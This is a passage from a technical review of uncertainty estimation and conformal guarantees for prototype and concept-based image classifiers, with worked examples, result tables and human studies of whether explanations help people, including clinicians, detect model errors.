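The main dataset contained 9,117 videos from 2,572 examinations at one hospital. On the test examinations, the network's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies for the three classes) was 80.0 per cent, compared with 78.3 per cent for the best earlier video network and 70.9 per cent for ProtoPNet, which used still images. On individual videos, the earlier video network was slightly better, at 76.0 per cent against 75.4. On TMED-2, a public collection of ultrasound images, accuracy was 79.7 per cent, compared with 74.6 per cent for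 an existing network. The software discarded TMED-2 images with high uncertainty before combining the rest into a diagnosis, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the prototypes.

The evidence that the extra prototypes recognise errors is weak. On validation clips, *a* was higher for a randomly chosen wrong prediction than for a randomly chosen right one 75 per cent of the time. In a version without uncertainty prototypes, entropy was higher for the wrong prediction 73 per cent of the time. With a few hundred errors, chance could easily produce a 2-point difference. The extra prototypes may have been more useful for classification, since balanced accuracy was 78.4 per cent with them and 76.1 per cent without. Vaseli and colleagues suggest that the extra prototypes keep the ordinary ones from fitting poor-quality videos too closely.

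The researchers also excluded examinations in which different measurements of the valve gave different severities. The network therefore had few patients on the border between two diagnoses to learn from, and its uncertainty probably reflects poor images more than difficult cases.

*Reliable Multi-View Learning with Conformal Prediction for Aortic Stenosis Classification in Echocardiography* (2024) later combined ProtoASNet with RT4U, a method that retrains a network to be less certain about uninformative inputs.

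### Doubt about a named attribute

The prototypes in an attribute prototype network stand for properties that people have named, such as a red crown or a white wing bar. In *A Simple and Explainable Method for Uncertainty Estimation Using Attribute Prototype Networks*, Zelenka, Göhring and colleagues (2023) calculate the uncertainty of a prediction from the similarity scores of these prototypes. They also use the distance to the nearest prototype to detect unfamiliar inputs, and report that the method gives valuable uncertainty information on several datasets.

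The names make it possible to explain the doubt. Suppose a species should have a red crown, a white wing bar and a black throat, and these features score 0.90, 0.85 and 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The software could report that the throat is in doubt, so a birdwatcher would know to check it.

Distance to the nearest prototype is a weaker safeguard because one familiar attribute can make an unfamiliar object look familiar, as happens with part prototypes.

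### Counting what is absent

A low score for an attribute can also be evidence for another class. *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations* builds this into its final layer, a radial-basis classifier, which calculates its scores from the closeness of the input to stored points. For each class, every prototype has one weight for being present and another for being absent, and all the weights of a class add up to 1:

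class score = Σ (presence weight × detection + absence weight × (1 − detection))

Each detection is a number between 0 and 1. The paper gives the example of a vermilion flycatcher, a red bird that the network tells apart from a cardinal partly by the absence of a cardinal's broad beak. Suppose the flycatcher has a weight of 0.6 for the presence of a pointed beak and 0.4 for the absence of a broad one. If the network detects a pointed beak at 0.9 and a broad beak at 0.1, the score is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.54 + 0.36 = 0.90. A user can see that 0.36 of this score comes from the absence of a broad beak.

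But the formula cannot distinguish an absent part from a hidden one. If a leaf covers the head, both detections might be 0, and the flycatcher would still score 0.40. A cardinal with a weight of 0.9 for the presence of a broad beak and 0.1 for the absence of a pointed one would score 0.10. The network would choose the flycatcher without detecting a beak, because when it detects nothing, the class that relies most on absence scores highest.

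An earlier version of the model let each class ignore a prototype to any degree. It then divided the class score by the weight that remained, so a class that ignored 99 per cent of every prototype could still reach a score of 1. The paper removes this option because near-total certainty should not come from almost no evidence. Under Dempster's rule, by contrast, a single support of 0.01 leaves 0.99 unassigned.

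The new layer classified birds, cars and pets with accuracies of 87.8, 93.0 and 93.9 per cent, compared with 84.3, 88.2 and 92.0 for PIP-Net with the same encoder. Without evidence from absence, accuracy fell to 28.6, 25.3 and 69.5 per cent, so an explanation of this network would be seriously incomplete if it listed only the parts that match. Evidence from absence is not always necessary, however, because PIP-Net uses none.

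The class scores are also not necessarily calibrated. Training stops penalising an image once the right class leads every other class by 0.025, so a score of 0.60 against 0.57 for the next class is enough. The 0.60 doesn't have to mean that 60% of such predictions are right.

### What a user can do with the answer

If a shadow covers the valve in a heart ultrasound, Denoeux's classifier might leave 0.7 of the belief unassigned. The doctor would then know not to rely on the diagnosis, but not why. ProtoASNet could show a similar training clip with a hidden valve, which suggests making another recording. A network with named attributes could mark the movement of the leaflets as uncertain, and the doctor could check it in another view. The radial-basis classifier could show that most of the score for "no stenosis" comes from the absence of calcium deposits, but the doctor would have to notice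 that the shadow might be hiding them.

The answers would differ for a type of artificial valve that the network has never seen. ProtoASNet's uncertainty prototypes represent kinds of difficulty that occurred in training, so a sharp picture of an unknown valve may match none of them. Vaseli and colleagues leave detecting such inputs to future work. Unassigned belief is better suited to this case, provided the encoder places the valve far from the known prototypes. A system could report both, using unassigned belief to warn about unfamiliar inputs and uncertainty prototypes to help identify familiar problems.

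## Can an explanation carry a statistical guarantee?

The uncertainty measures described so far have no fixed relation to how often the network is wrong. An unassigned belief of 0.7, for example, may be a useful warning, but it does not determine the error rate. Conformal prediction controls the error rate by replacing the single answer with a set of answers, which contains the right one with an average frequency that the user chooses in advance.

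### How conformal prediction works

The method needs a trained network, labelled examples that the network did not train on, and a strangeness score, which is higher when an answer fits an input less well. A common choice is 1 minus the probability the network assigns to the answer. If the network assigns the right species a probability of 0.7, the strangeness score is 0.3.

Suppose an engineer has 99 held-out photographs and accepts an error rate of 10 per cent. The procedure is:

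1. Compute the strangeness of the right species for each held-out photograph.
2. Sort the 99 scores and use the 90th smallest as the cut-off.
3. For a new photograph, compute the strangeness of every species and keep each one that does not exceed the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.85, the set contains every species with a probability of at least 0.15. For a photograph with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 for three species, the set contains the first two.

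The correct species for the new photograph also has a strangeness score. If the photograph comes from the same source as the held-out ones, this score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all 100 scores are sorted, so it falls in the first 90, at or below the cut-off, 90 per cent of the time. The formal condition is exchangeability, which means reordering the examples would not change their joint probability.

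With n held-out examples and an error rate ε, the cut-off is the kth smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up. With eight examples and a 10 per cent error rate, k is 9, but there are only eight scores, so the set has to include every species.

This argument doesn't require the network to be accurate or well calibrated. A poor network reaches the same coverage with larger sets, so *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats a large set as a sign of high uncertainty.

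### Sets of concepts

Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Modeling Uncertainties of Self-explaining Neural Networks via Conformal Prediction*, apply the procedure to explanations as well as classes. Their method, unSENN, works on a finished network. For a concept bottleneck model, it measures how far the predicted concept scores are from the concept labels:

strangeness = Σ (1 − score) over the concepts present + λ Σ score over the concepts absent

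Suppose a bird has a striped wing and a hooked beak but no red crown, and the network scores these concepts at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2. With λ = 1, the strangeness is 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.6. The experiments use λ = 0, which counts only the concepts the bird has, so the strangeness is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4.

Qian and colleagues tested unSENN on two datasets in which each image has one true concept. In the first, the concept is a handwritten digit and the class is a range, such as "4 or 5". In the second, CIFAR-100, the concept is one of 100 kinds of object and the class is one of 20 broader groups, so "girl" is a concept that explains the class "people". They held out 10 per cent of the data and compared unSENN with a simple method that adds concepts in order of probability until the total passes the desired coverage. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the set left out the true concept.

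| Target error | Digits, unSENN | Digits, simple method | CIFAR-100, unSENN | CIFAR-100, simple method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.7 | 0.3 | 4.4 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 9.4 | 0.3 | 9.1 | 10.0 |
| 15 | 13.9 | 0.4 | 13.7 | 12.1 |
| 20 | 17.4 | 0.5 | 17.7 | 13.6 |

unSENN's error stayed just below the target every time. The simple method exceeded the 5 per cent target on CIFAR-100 and was much more cautious than necessary on the digits. In this setting an explanation does carry a guarantee, because the labels determine whether it is right. However, the tables do not give the size of the concept sets, so it is unclear how much they narrow down the explanation.

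### From concepts to classes

unSENN then looks for every class that the network could have predicted if its concept scores had been slightly different. The cut-off Q limits the total change. Suppose the final layer chooses "zebra" over "horse" when the score for stripes is above 0.5, and an image scores 0.6. If Q is 0.3, the score could fall to 0.3, so the set includes both animals. If Q is 0.05, only "zebra" remains.

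With many concepts, the software cannot try every combination of scores. It uses a technique from adversarial attacks, which search for small changes that alter a network's output. For each class in turn, it adjusts the concept scores, without exceeding Q, to try to raise that class's total above the totals of the other classes. If it succeeds, it adds the class to the set. The search can miss a class that is reachable, so the set may be too small.

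Qian and colleagues state a theorem that the resulting class set contains the right class with the chosen frequency. The theorem assumes only exchangeability, and its proof uses no property of the final layer. Exchangeability alone is not enough to guarantee this, because a final layer that always output "zebra" would leave the concept sets and their coverage unchanged, but every class set would contain only "zebra" and would be wrong for every other animal.

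Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models*, supply the missing condition for extending a guarantee from concepts to classes. If a concept set has coverage 1 − β, the set of classes derived from it has coverage of at least (1 − β)δ, where δ is the probability that the derived set contains the right class when the concept set contains the true concepts. If the true concepts always lead to the right class, δ equals 1. They warn that the true concepts may not always do so when the final layer learns its rule from data, as it does in unSENN. In one of their datasets, dogs and horses have identical concept labels, as do cars and trucks, so δ is 0.8. Concept coverage of 90 per cent then guarantees class coverage of only 72 per cent.

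unSENN's own results suggest that the problem is real. The next table gives its results for classes at a target error of 10 per cent. "Standard conformal" applies the ordinary procedure directly to the class probabilities.

| Dataset | Method | Sets with one class, and the right one (%) | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | unSENN | 98.8 | 1.00 |
| Digits | Simple method | 98.5 | 1.01 |
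| Digits | Standard conformal | 90.3 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-100 | unSENN | 84.7 | 1.03 |
| CIFAR-100 | Simple method | 78.6 | 1.28 |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard conformal | 80.5 | 1.15 |

Qian and colleagues call the third column "label coverage", but coverage normally counts every set that contains the right class, whatever its size. By that measure, unSENN's coverage on CIFAR-100 would be at most about 88 per cent, below the guaranteed 90. Its sets always include the predicted class, because the unchanged scores produce that class. The sets contain 1.03 classes on average, so at most about 3 per cent of them can contain more than one, and the 88 per cent estimate assumes that all of these include the right class.

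The definition also puts standard conformal prediction at a disadvantage, because it counts a set of two labels as a failure even when one of them is correct. On the digits, standard conformal prediction's 90.3 per cent is almost exactly the level it guarantees. unSENN's figure there is higher, but its sets nearly always contain only the network's prediction, so users can rarely tell from them which images are doubtful.

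### Guaranteeing both at once

Bortolotti and colleagues' method, COCOCO, builds separate conformal sets for the concepts and the class, then removes any member of one set that is consistent with nothing in the other. Suppose the task is to add two handwritten digits. The concept set contains the pairs (3, 5), (3, 6) and (8, 5), and the class set contains the sums 8, 9 and 11. COCOCO removes the pair (8, 5) because its sum, 13, is not in the class set, and it removes the sum 11 because no pair in the concept set adds up to 11.

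If the concept set and the class set each have an error rate of 10 per cent and the rule linking them is correct, each trimmed set has coverage of at least 80 per cent. On chest X-rays, trimming reduced the average number of concept combinations from 5.3 to 2.9 and their coverage from 91 to 83 per cent.

A guarantee for a whole explanation is harder to meet when there are many concepts. The basic version divides the permitted error among the concepts, so with ten concepts and a total error of 10 per cent, each concept may be wrong only 1 per cent of the time. The bird photographs have labels for 312 concepts, which would leave about 0.03 per cent for each. A finite cut-off would then require at least 3,119 held-out photographs.

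COCOCO can also work with a limit on set size. After the engineer sets the limit, it chooses the error rate using e-values, a different kind of statistical score. With at most two classes and five concept combinations per X-ray, the sets contained an average of 1.80 classes and 3.57 combinations. Coverage was 91 per cent for classes and 89 per cent for combinations, while the guaranteed coverage averaged only 82 and 77 per cent.

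A poor explanation can satisfy the guarantee if the set is large enough. Bortolotti and colleagues trained one network to predict the sum of two digits without labels for the individual digits. It learned to predict many sums correctly from misidentified digits. Before trimming, the conformal concept set contained all 100 possible pairs, so it always included the correct pair but gave no information.

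### When nobody has labelled the right match

A prototype network's matches have no labels, so Qian and colleagues use the class label instead. Their strangeness score is the smallest total change in the distances to the prototypes that would make the final layer predict the right class with a chosen level of confidence.

For example, suppose a network has one prototype for a 4 and one for a 9, applies softmax to the negative squared distances, and must give the right digit a probability of about 90 per cent. The squared distance to the wrong prototype must then exceed the squared distance to the right one by about 2.25. A 4 with squared distances of 2 to the 4 prototype and 5 to the 9 prototype already meets this condition, so its strangeness is 0. A 4 with squared distances of 4 and 3.5 is closer to the wrong prototype, and its strangeness is 2.75, the total amount by which those values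 must change to meet the condition.

The held-out scores again give a cut-off Q, and the set for a new image contains every class that the network could predict if the distances changed by no more than Q. If the search is exact and the confidence level is above 50 per cent, the set contains the right class with the chosen frequency. This holds for any final layer because the strangeness score depends on that layer's predictions. The class guarantee is therefore sounder for prototypes than for concepts.

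The strangeness score measures how far the network is from the right class, not how far its matches are from any true matches. A network that identified every bird from compression traces could have a strangeness of 0 for every photograph while displaying matches between heads.

The implementation also weakens the guarantee. The software estimates the held-out scores by moving the distances until the loss is close to its target, but it uses a different search to build sets for new images. If this second search misses a reachable class, coverage may fall below the guaranteed level. The software would avoid this problem if it scored every candidate class with the same procedure it uses for the held-out images, even if that procedure were approximate.

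Qian and colleagues tested the prototype version only on handwritten digits, using a network with whole-image prototypes. At a 10 per cent target error, 98.4 per cent of the sets contained only the right digit, and the average set size was 1.00. The network's accuracy was also 98.4 per cent, so the sets were almost always the same as its ordinary predictions. They did not test a part-prototype network or measure whether the explanations were correct.

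Existing labels could support a guarantee about one part of an explanation, the location of a match. The bird photographs have marked body parts, so the strangeness score for a prototype meant to represent a beak could be the distance in pixels between the displayed match and the marked beak. If the 90th smallest of 99 such distances were 20 pixels, a circle of that radius around a new match would contain the beak at least 90 per cent of the time, provided the beak was visible. The guarantee would not rule out that the network made the match for the wrong reason.

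### A guarantee about the network's own decision

A method can also guarantee that an explanation includes enough of the evidence to reproduce the network's prediction. *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (Alkhatib and Lowry, 2025) does this for post-hoc explanations that score each pixel's importance. Calibration doesn't require true explanations, because the software can run the network again and check whether it predicts the same class.

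For each held-out image, Alkhatib and Lowry's method keeps only the most important pixels, replaces the rest with a fixed value, and finds the highest importance threshold at which the prediction is unchanged. It then chooses a threshold low enough to preserve the prediction for the desired share of these images and applies it to new ones. An explainer that assigned importance at random could also meet the guarantee, but it might have to keep almost the whole image. Alkhatib and Lowry therefore compare explainers by the size of the region each one needs to keep.

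This guarantee also has a gap. The region contains a smaller region that preserves the prediction, but the additional pixels could change that prediction.

A version for prototype networks, which Alkhatib and Lowry did not test, could count matches instead of pixels. For each held-out photograph, the software would rank the matches from strongest to weakest, keep only the top ones, and replace the other scores with typical values. It would then find the number of matches beyond which keeping more no longer changes the class. If the 90th smallest of 99 such numbers were 12, the top 12 matches would reproduce the network's class for at least 90 per cent of new photographs. This guarantee is weaker than the strict proof that needed 217 matches on average for a correctly classified bird, but it might require far fewer matches.

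### Prototypes made of named concepts

Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, combine prototypes with concept labels. Each class has one prototype, a list of ones and zeros that records which named concepts should be present. An encoder predicts the concepts in an image, and the network chooses the class whose prototype is closest. The distance is a sum of per-concept differences, so the software can show how much each concept contributes.

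This is their example for one image and its closest prototype:

| Concept | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted score | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Mismatch | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The total distance is 1.4. The largest part comes from concept 7, which should be absent but has a score of 0.5, so a user would check that concept first.

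The distance to the prototype of the right class is also the strangeness score. If the cut-off were 2, an image 1.4 away from one class's prototype and 1.8 away from another's would get a set containing both classes. An image more than 2 away from every prototype would get an empty set, which Zhang and colleagues treat as a rejection.

They set a target coverage of 95 per cent and compared the model with logistic regression, a standard classifier that uses a weighted sum of the concept scores. Their "set accuracy" seems to leave out empty sets, since the prototype model's set accuracy on the birds was 95.0 per cent even though 53.3 per cent of its sets were empty. The table's last column estimates coverage over all images by multiplying set accuracy by the share of sets that were not empty. All figures except set size are percentages.

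| Images | Classifier | Accuracy | Set accuracy | Set size | Empty sets | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Prototypes | 76.0 | 95.0 | 1 | 53.3 | 44 |
| Birds | Logistic regression | 76.5 | 92.1 | 1 | 29.5 | 65 |
| Skin lesions | Prototypes | 64.8 | 94.4 | 3.38 | 0 | 94 |
| Skin lesions | Logistic regression | 66.3 | 87.3 | 2.15 | 0 | 87 |
| Ten kinds of object | Prototypes | 99.0 | 99.9 | 1 | 5.4 | 95 |
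| Ten kinds of object | Logistic regression | 99.2 | 99.96 | 1 | 5.1 | 95 |

On the bird photographs, coverage was far below the target with both classifiers. Zhang and colleagues note that accuracy on these photographs was much lower in testing than in training. If the held-out photographs resembled the training data more than the test data, the cut-off would have been too strict for the test photographs. On the skin lesions, the prototype model's coverage came close to the target, but its sets contained more than three of the five diagnoses on average.

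An empty set never contains the right class, so it counts as an error in the guarantee. When a network is 99 per cent accurate and the target is 95 per cent, the procedure can reach its target error only by rejecting images that the network would have classified correctly. This explains most of the rejections on the ten kinds of object. The guarantee limits how often the model rejects familiar images but does not ensure that it will reject unfamiliar ones, and density thresholds have the same problem.

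The prototype model coped better than logistic regression when the researchers corrupted some concept scores. But the guarantee covers only the class, so the explanation can still be wrong. If the encoder gives an absent concept a score of 0.9, the explanation will show a mismatch of only 0.1 for a prototype that expects that concept.

### Probabilities without a guarantee

*Probabilistic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2023) describes uncertainty about each concept with a probability distribution instead of a set. Its model, ProbCBM, predicts a new Gaussian for every concept in every image, whereas Prob-PSENN learns a distribution over the prototypes of each class. If the tail is hidden, the Gaussian for the tail concept should be wider.

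Each concept has two learned reference points in latent space, one for "present" and one for "absent". The model draws points from the Gaussian and computes for each:

probability of presence = 1 / (1 + e^(−a (distance to "absent" − distance to "present")))

The model learns the constant a. With a = 2 and distances of 1.5 and 0.5, the probability is 88 per cent. The model averages these probabilities over the draws and reports the width of the Gaussian as a separate measure of uncertainty. It then passes the drawn points for all concepts through a linear layer to predict the class. The uncertainty about the class therefore follows from the uncertainty about the concepts, and a user can trace it to an uncertain concept, such as the tail or belly.

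According to *Tell Me How Sure You Are* (2026), concept uncertainty in ProbCBM is associated with lower accuracy and rises when the relevant part of an image is covered. However, *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) found that ProbCBM often gave low uncertainty to concepts that were hard to see. That paper proposes a competing method and compares the two on only a sample of images. It also rescales two different measures of uncertainty to run from 0 to 1, which does not make their values equivalent.

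*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) describes a later model that gives an interval for each concept in a text. By default, five small networks each predict a probability, and the interval runs from the lowest to the highest. The variance of the predictions measures epistemic uncertainty, while a separate output estimates ambiguity in the text. If the five predictions are 0.55, 0.60, 0.62, 0.70 and 0.80, the interval is 0.55 to 0.80. This calculation does not guarantee that the interval contains the true probability with any particular frequency.

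Conformal prediction could use these uncertainties in its strangeness score. For example, dividing each concept's mismatch by the width of its Gaussian would produce larger sets for images with hidden parts. The coverage guarantee would hold even if the widths were inaccurate, though the sets might be larger than necessary.

The guarantee would still depend on the held-out labels. Kim and colleagues point out that datasets often give every image of a class the same concept labels, so a bird with a hidden tail may still have a label for tail colour. A concept set calibrated on such labels would contain the species' usual features with the promised frequency, whether or not they were visible in the photograph.

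### Average coverage and changing data

Coverage of 90 per cent is an average over cases. Suppose 90 per cent of photographs are sharp, and the method covers 95 per cent of them but only 45 per cent of the blurred ones. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90, so the guarantee holds, but the set for a blurred photograph has only a 45 per cent chance of containing the right answer.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that exact guarantees for individual cases are impossible without assumptions about how the data arise. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) develops a method with an intermediate guarantee, which controls coverage across a chosen collection of groups. In the simplest case, an engineer could calculate one cut-off for sharp photographs and another for blurred ones, but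 each group would need enough labelled examples. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) provides ways to measure how far a method falls short of case-by-case coverage.

The 90 per cent is also an average over possible sets of held-out examples. With 99 examples, the coverage of a particular cut-off typically differs from 90 per cent by about 3 percentage points, and with 999 by about 1 point. Qian and colleagues likewise found that error rates varied less when they held out more data.

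More held-out examples do not help if new data come from a different source. A cut-off calculated from one hospital's scans may be too strict at another hospital with a different scanner, because the right diagnoses will tend to have higher strangeness scores there. The sets would then miss the right diagnosis more often than promised, and the software would give no warning. The second hospital could check for this by labelling some of its own scans and counting how often the sets contain the right diagnosis.

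## How should the uncertainty be shown, and does showing it help people?

A measure of uncertainty is useful only if it helps people accept a network's right answers and question its wrong ones. Whether it does depends on how the uncertainty is shown as well as how it is calculated, because the same uncertainty can be shown as a number, a curve or a set of pictures, or the network can give no answer.

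### Six displays for one doubtful digit

Suppose a handwritten digit could be a 4 or a 9 because the loop at the top is almost closed. In the two-dimensional latent space of the earlier Prob-PSENN example, the clouds of 4s and 9s have centres four units apart, each with a standard deviation of 1. The digit lies 1.9 units from the centre of the 4s and 2.1 from the centre of the 9s. With a fixed prototype at each centre, a network would choose 4 with 69 per cent confidence.

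| Display | What the user sees | Doubt it conveys | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare number | Distance to the 4: 1.9 | None | A 9 fits almost as well |
| Range of distances | 4: 1.0 to 3.4; 9: 1.2 to 3.6 | The two classes are hard to separate | Which feature is ambiguous |
| Nearest prototypes of both classes | Pictures of similar 4s and similar 9s | What makes the digit ambiguous | How serious the rival is |
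| Concept mismatches | The loop fits neither class well | Which feature to check | Errors in the concept scores |
| Set of labels | 4 or 9 | More than one answer is plausible | Which is likelier, and why |
| Refusal with a reason | No answer: could be a 4 or a 9 | The kind of doubt | The evidence for each answer |

The number means little without a comparison. A user who sees only "1.9" cannot tell that about 84 per cent of real 4s lie closer to the centre of their cloud than this digit does.

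The ranges in the table cover the middle 80 per cent of the distances to randomly drawn prototypes. Vadillo and colleagues draw the whole distribution as a curve for each class, next to a box plot of the class probabilities. The curves for 4 and 9 overlap heavily for an ambiguous digit, but also for a shoe equally far from both classes' prototypes. To tell these cases apart, a user would need the chart to show the usual distances for real 4s and 9s. Users might also mistake the width of a curve for measurement error, when it mainly reflects how differently people write the digit.

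Vadillo and colleagues propose showing pictures as well. The sampled prototypes of the predicted class closest to the input support the prediction, and the closest ones from other classes serve as counterarguments. The most distant prototypes of the predicted class show what else the class can look like. One of their examples shows the four nearest prototypes and the most distant one for each of the four most likely classes. For the doubtful digit, a user could compare 4s that have a nearly closed top with 9s that have a slightly open one.

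A counterargument can also create doubt when there is little reason for it. Because the software picks the most similar of 50 sampled 9s, the 9 it shows would typically be only about 2 units away from even a perfectly typical 4, which is four units from the centre of the 9s. For the doubtful digit, the nearest 9 would be about 0.5 units away. The software could print these distances under the pictures, or leave out the rival class when the curves barely overlap.

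A concept table shows where to look. It requires a model with named concepts, such as the one by Zhang and colleagues, which compares an image's concept scores with a list of the concepts each class should have. For the doubtful digit, the table might be:

| Concept | Score | Expected in a 4 | Mismatch with a 4 | Expected in a 9 | Mismatch with a 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed loop | 0.5 | no | 0.5 | yes | 0.5 |
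| Straight stem | 0.9 | yes | 0.1 | yes | 0.1 |
| Bar that crosses the stem | 0.6 | yes | 0.4 | no | 0.6 |
| Total | | | 1.0 | | 1.2 |

If a person looks at the digit and decides the loop is closed, the totals become 1.5 and 0.7, and the answer changes to 9. Zhang and colleagues draw the mismatches as a bar chart. A concept that should be present gets a full-height bar, green for the part the model detected and yellow for the part it did not. A concept that should be absent gets a red bar as high as its score. The yellow and red areas add up to the distance from the prototype. The chart can't show whether a score of 0.5 means the loop is half closed or the model is bad at recognising loops.

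A set of labels from conformal prediction is quick to read, but its average coverage may not hold for ambiguous digits.

A refusal is even simpler, but its usefulness depends on the reason given with it. A reader told "could be a 4 or a 9" can look at the surrounding text, while one told "resembles no known digit" can check whether the scanner captured a digit at all. The rule for refusing also matters, since Prob-PSENN's distance threshold of 0.95 would not lead it to refuse this digit.

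### What people did with prototype explanations

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) published the first human studies of ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. They recruited 950 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk for 19 studies of 50 people each. Most participants knew little about machine learning. The studies compared the two prototype networks with GradCAM and BagNet, which explain a prediction with a heatmap.

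In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible classes and chose the class they thought was right. The images showed birds, and the researchers left out the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

Pilot tests had shown that the full explanations were overwhelming, so for ProtoPNet the researchers removed most of the technical detail and focused on the matches between prototypes and parts of the photograph. For ProtoTree, which can take up to ten steps to reach a decision, participants in the distinction task made only the last two decisions themselves.

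The table gives the results for birds in per cent. The last column covers only photographs that the network had classified correctly, and guessing would give 25 per cent.

| Method | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Right class chosen from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 54.5 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 33.8 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 45.6 |
| GradCAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 71.2 |

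ProtoPNet's users believed more than half of its wrong predictions, though this was the lowest share of the four methods. ProtoTree's users believed wrong predictions almost as often as right ones. Their judgements of whether ProtoTree was right were correct 53.6 per cent of the time, which is not statistically distinguishable from guessing. In another version of the study, participants picked the first step they disagreed with, and the result was similar, at 52.8 per cent. Difficulty understanding decision trees probably does not explain this, since participants correctly answered 86.5 per cent of the questions about a simple example tree.

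Participants also rated how similar each prototype looked to the matching part of the photograph. For ProtoTree, these ratings had almost no linear relationship with the network's similarity scores (correlation 0.06). Showing the score more precisely would not fix this. An entry such as "4.4 ± 0.2" could correctly describe how much the score varies, but the user would still learn almost nothing from it about whether the two patches look alike.

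The evidence on ProtoPNet's similarity scores is less clear. Kim and colleagues found rank correlations of −0.25 in one task and −0.52 in the other, neither statistically significant. They looked for a negative correlation, presumably because the strongest match has rank 1. If so, both results suggest some agreement between people and the network. The reported p-values of 0.49 and 0.12 correspond to about ten data points each, too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

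Participants wanted explanations even though they often could not use them to detect errors. They said they would switch to a model without explanations only if it were, on average, 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones. People's satisfaction with a display is therefore weak evidence that it helps them.

HIVE did not test any display of uncertainty. It also had no group without explanations, because the species names were removed and such a group would have had nothing to judge. The results show that people believed many wrong predictions when they saw explanations, but not how many they would have believed without them.

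### Newer studies and a test with clinicians

Later studies have repeated some of HIVE's findings. *EPIC* (2025) adds prototypes to a trained image network as a post-hoc explanation. Participants recognised the network's correct predictions better than chance but had trouble identifying its errors.

In *ProDG* (2026), which explains networks that are already trained, participants chose which of two prototype explanations fitted an image better. One showed the classes the network had activated most strongly, and the other showed random classes. The results suggest that the explanations contain useful information about the class. But this task is easier than detecting an error, because a network's wrong answer is usually also a strongly activated class and often looks plausible.

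*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in which two groups of 25 people judged the decisions of a program that drives a simulated racing car. One group saw prototypes, which were typical driving situations, and the other saw no explanation. When the program failed in unfamiliar conditions, the group without explanations tended to overestimate its safety, while the prototype group rated it more accurately. The prototypes did not increase people's overall confidence. The groups were small, but the experiment shows that prototypes can help people anticipate failures even without a separate uncertainty score.

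*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant test for medicine. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images in each of three stages. They worked first alone, then with a part-prototype model's prediction, and finally with both the prediction and a prototype explanation made up of images and heatmaps.

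| | Alone | With prediction | With prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (days) | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| Agreement with the model (%) | 35 | 70 | 73 |

Seeing the model's prediction greatly reduced the clinicians' errors. Adding explanations reduced them further, but not by a statistically significant amount, and practice could account for some of that improvement because the explanations always came in the last stage. The clinicians' confidence rose slightly but significantly when the explanations appeared. Their trust in the model and reliance on it did not change significantly, although agreement with the statement "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.5 to 3.1 out of 5.

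Individual results varied widely around these averages. One clinician agreed with the model on 49 per cent of the images without explanations and 98 per cent with them. For another, agreement fell from 97 to 69 per cent. Some clinicians became less accurate. The clinicians who said the explanations helped them were generally the ones who improved, but nothing the researchers knew beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would benefit.

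The model's average error in this study was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better on average by copying it every time. Nicolson and colleagues counted reliance as appropriate when a clinician followed the model on images where it was more accurate than the clinician, or ignored it where it was less accurate. By this measure, reliance was appropriate 65.8 per cent of the time without explanations and 69.2 per cent with them, which again was not a significant difference. With explanations, clinicians ignored better advice more than twice as often as they followed worse advice, so over-reliance was not the main problem.

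A useful uncertainty display here would have shown the clinicians when they could safely follow the model, as well as when to doubt it. The task was also unusual, because sonographers normally calculate fetal age from measurements and are not trained to estimate it by eye. They might respond differently in a task where they are more accurate than the model.

Compared with HIVE, these newer studies add expert participants and comparisons against showing no explanation. They test whether prototypes help people, but not whether showing the prototypes' uncertainty does.

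### Indirect evidence from other kinds of explanation

Researchers have tested uncertainty displays and error detection with other kinds of explanation. These studies are only indirect evidence for prototype networks.

The study closest to prototypes is *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann, 2024), in which 1,200 people tried to identify three easily confused species of wild bee. Each person classified ten images alone, ten with help from an image network, then ten more alone. The form of help differed between six groups of 200. Five groups saw the network's softmax confidence, and four of these also saw an explanation. The table shows how often people in each group agreed with the network when it was wrong.

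| Help from the network | Agreement with wrong predictions (%) |
|---|---|
| Predicted species only | 47.3 |
| Species and confidence | 52.3 |
| Species, confidence and concepts (CoProNN) | 47.7 |
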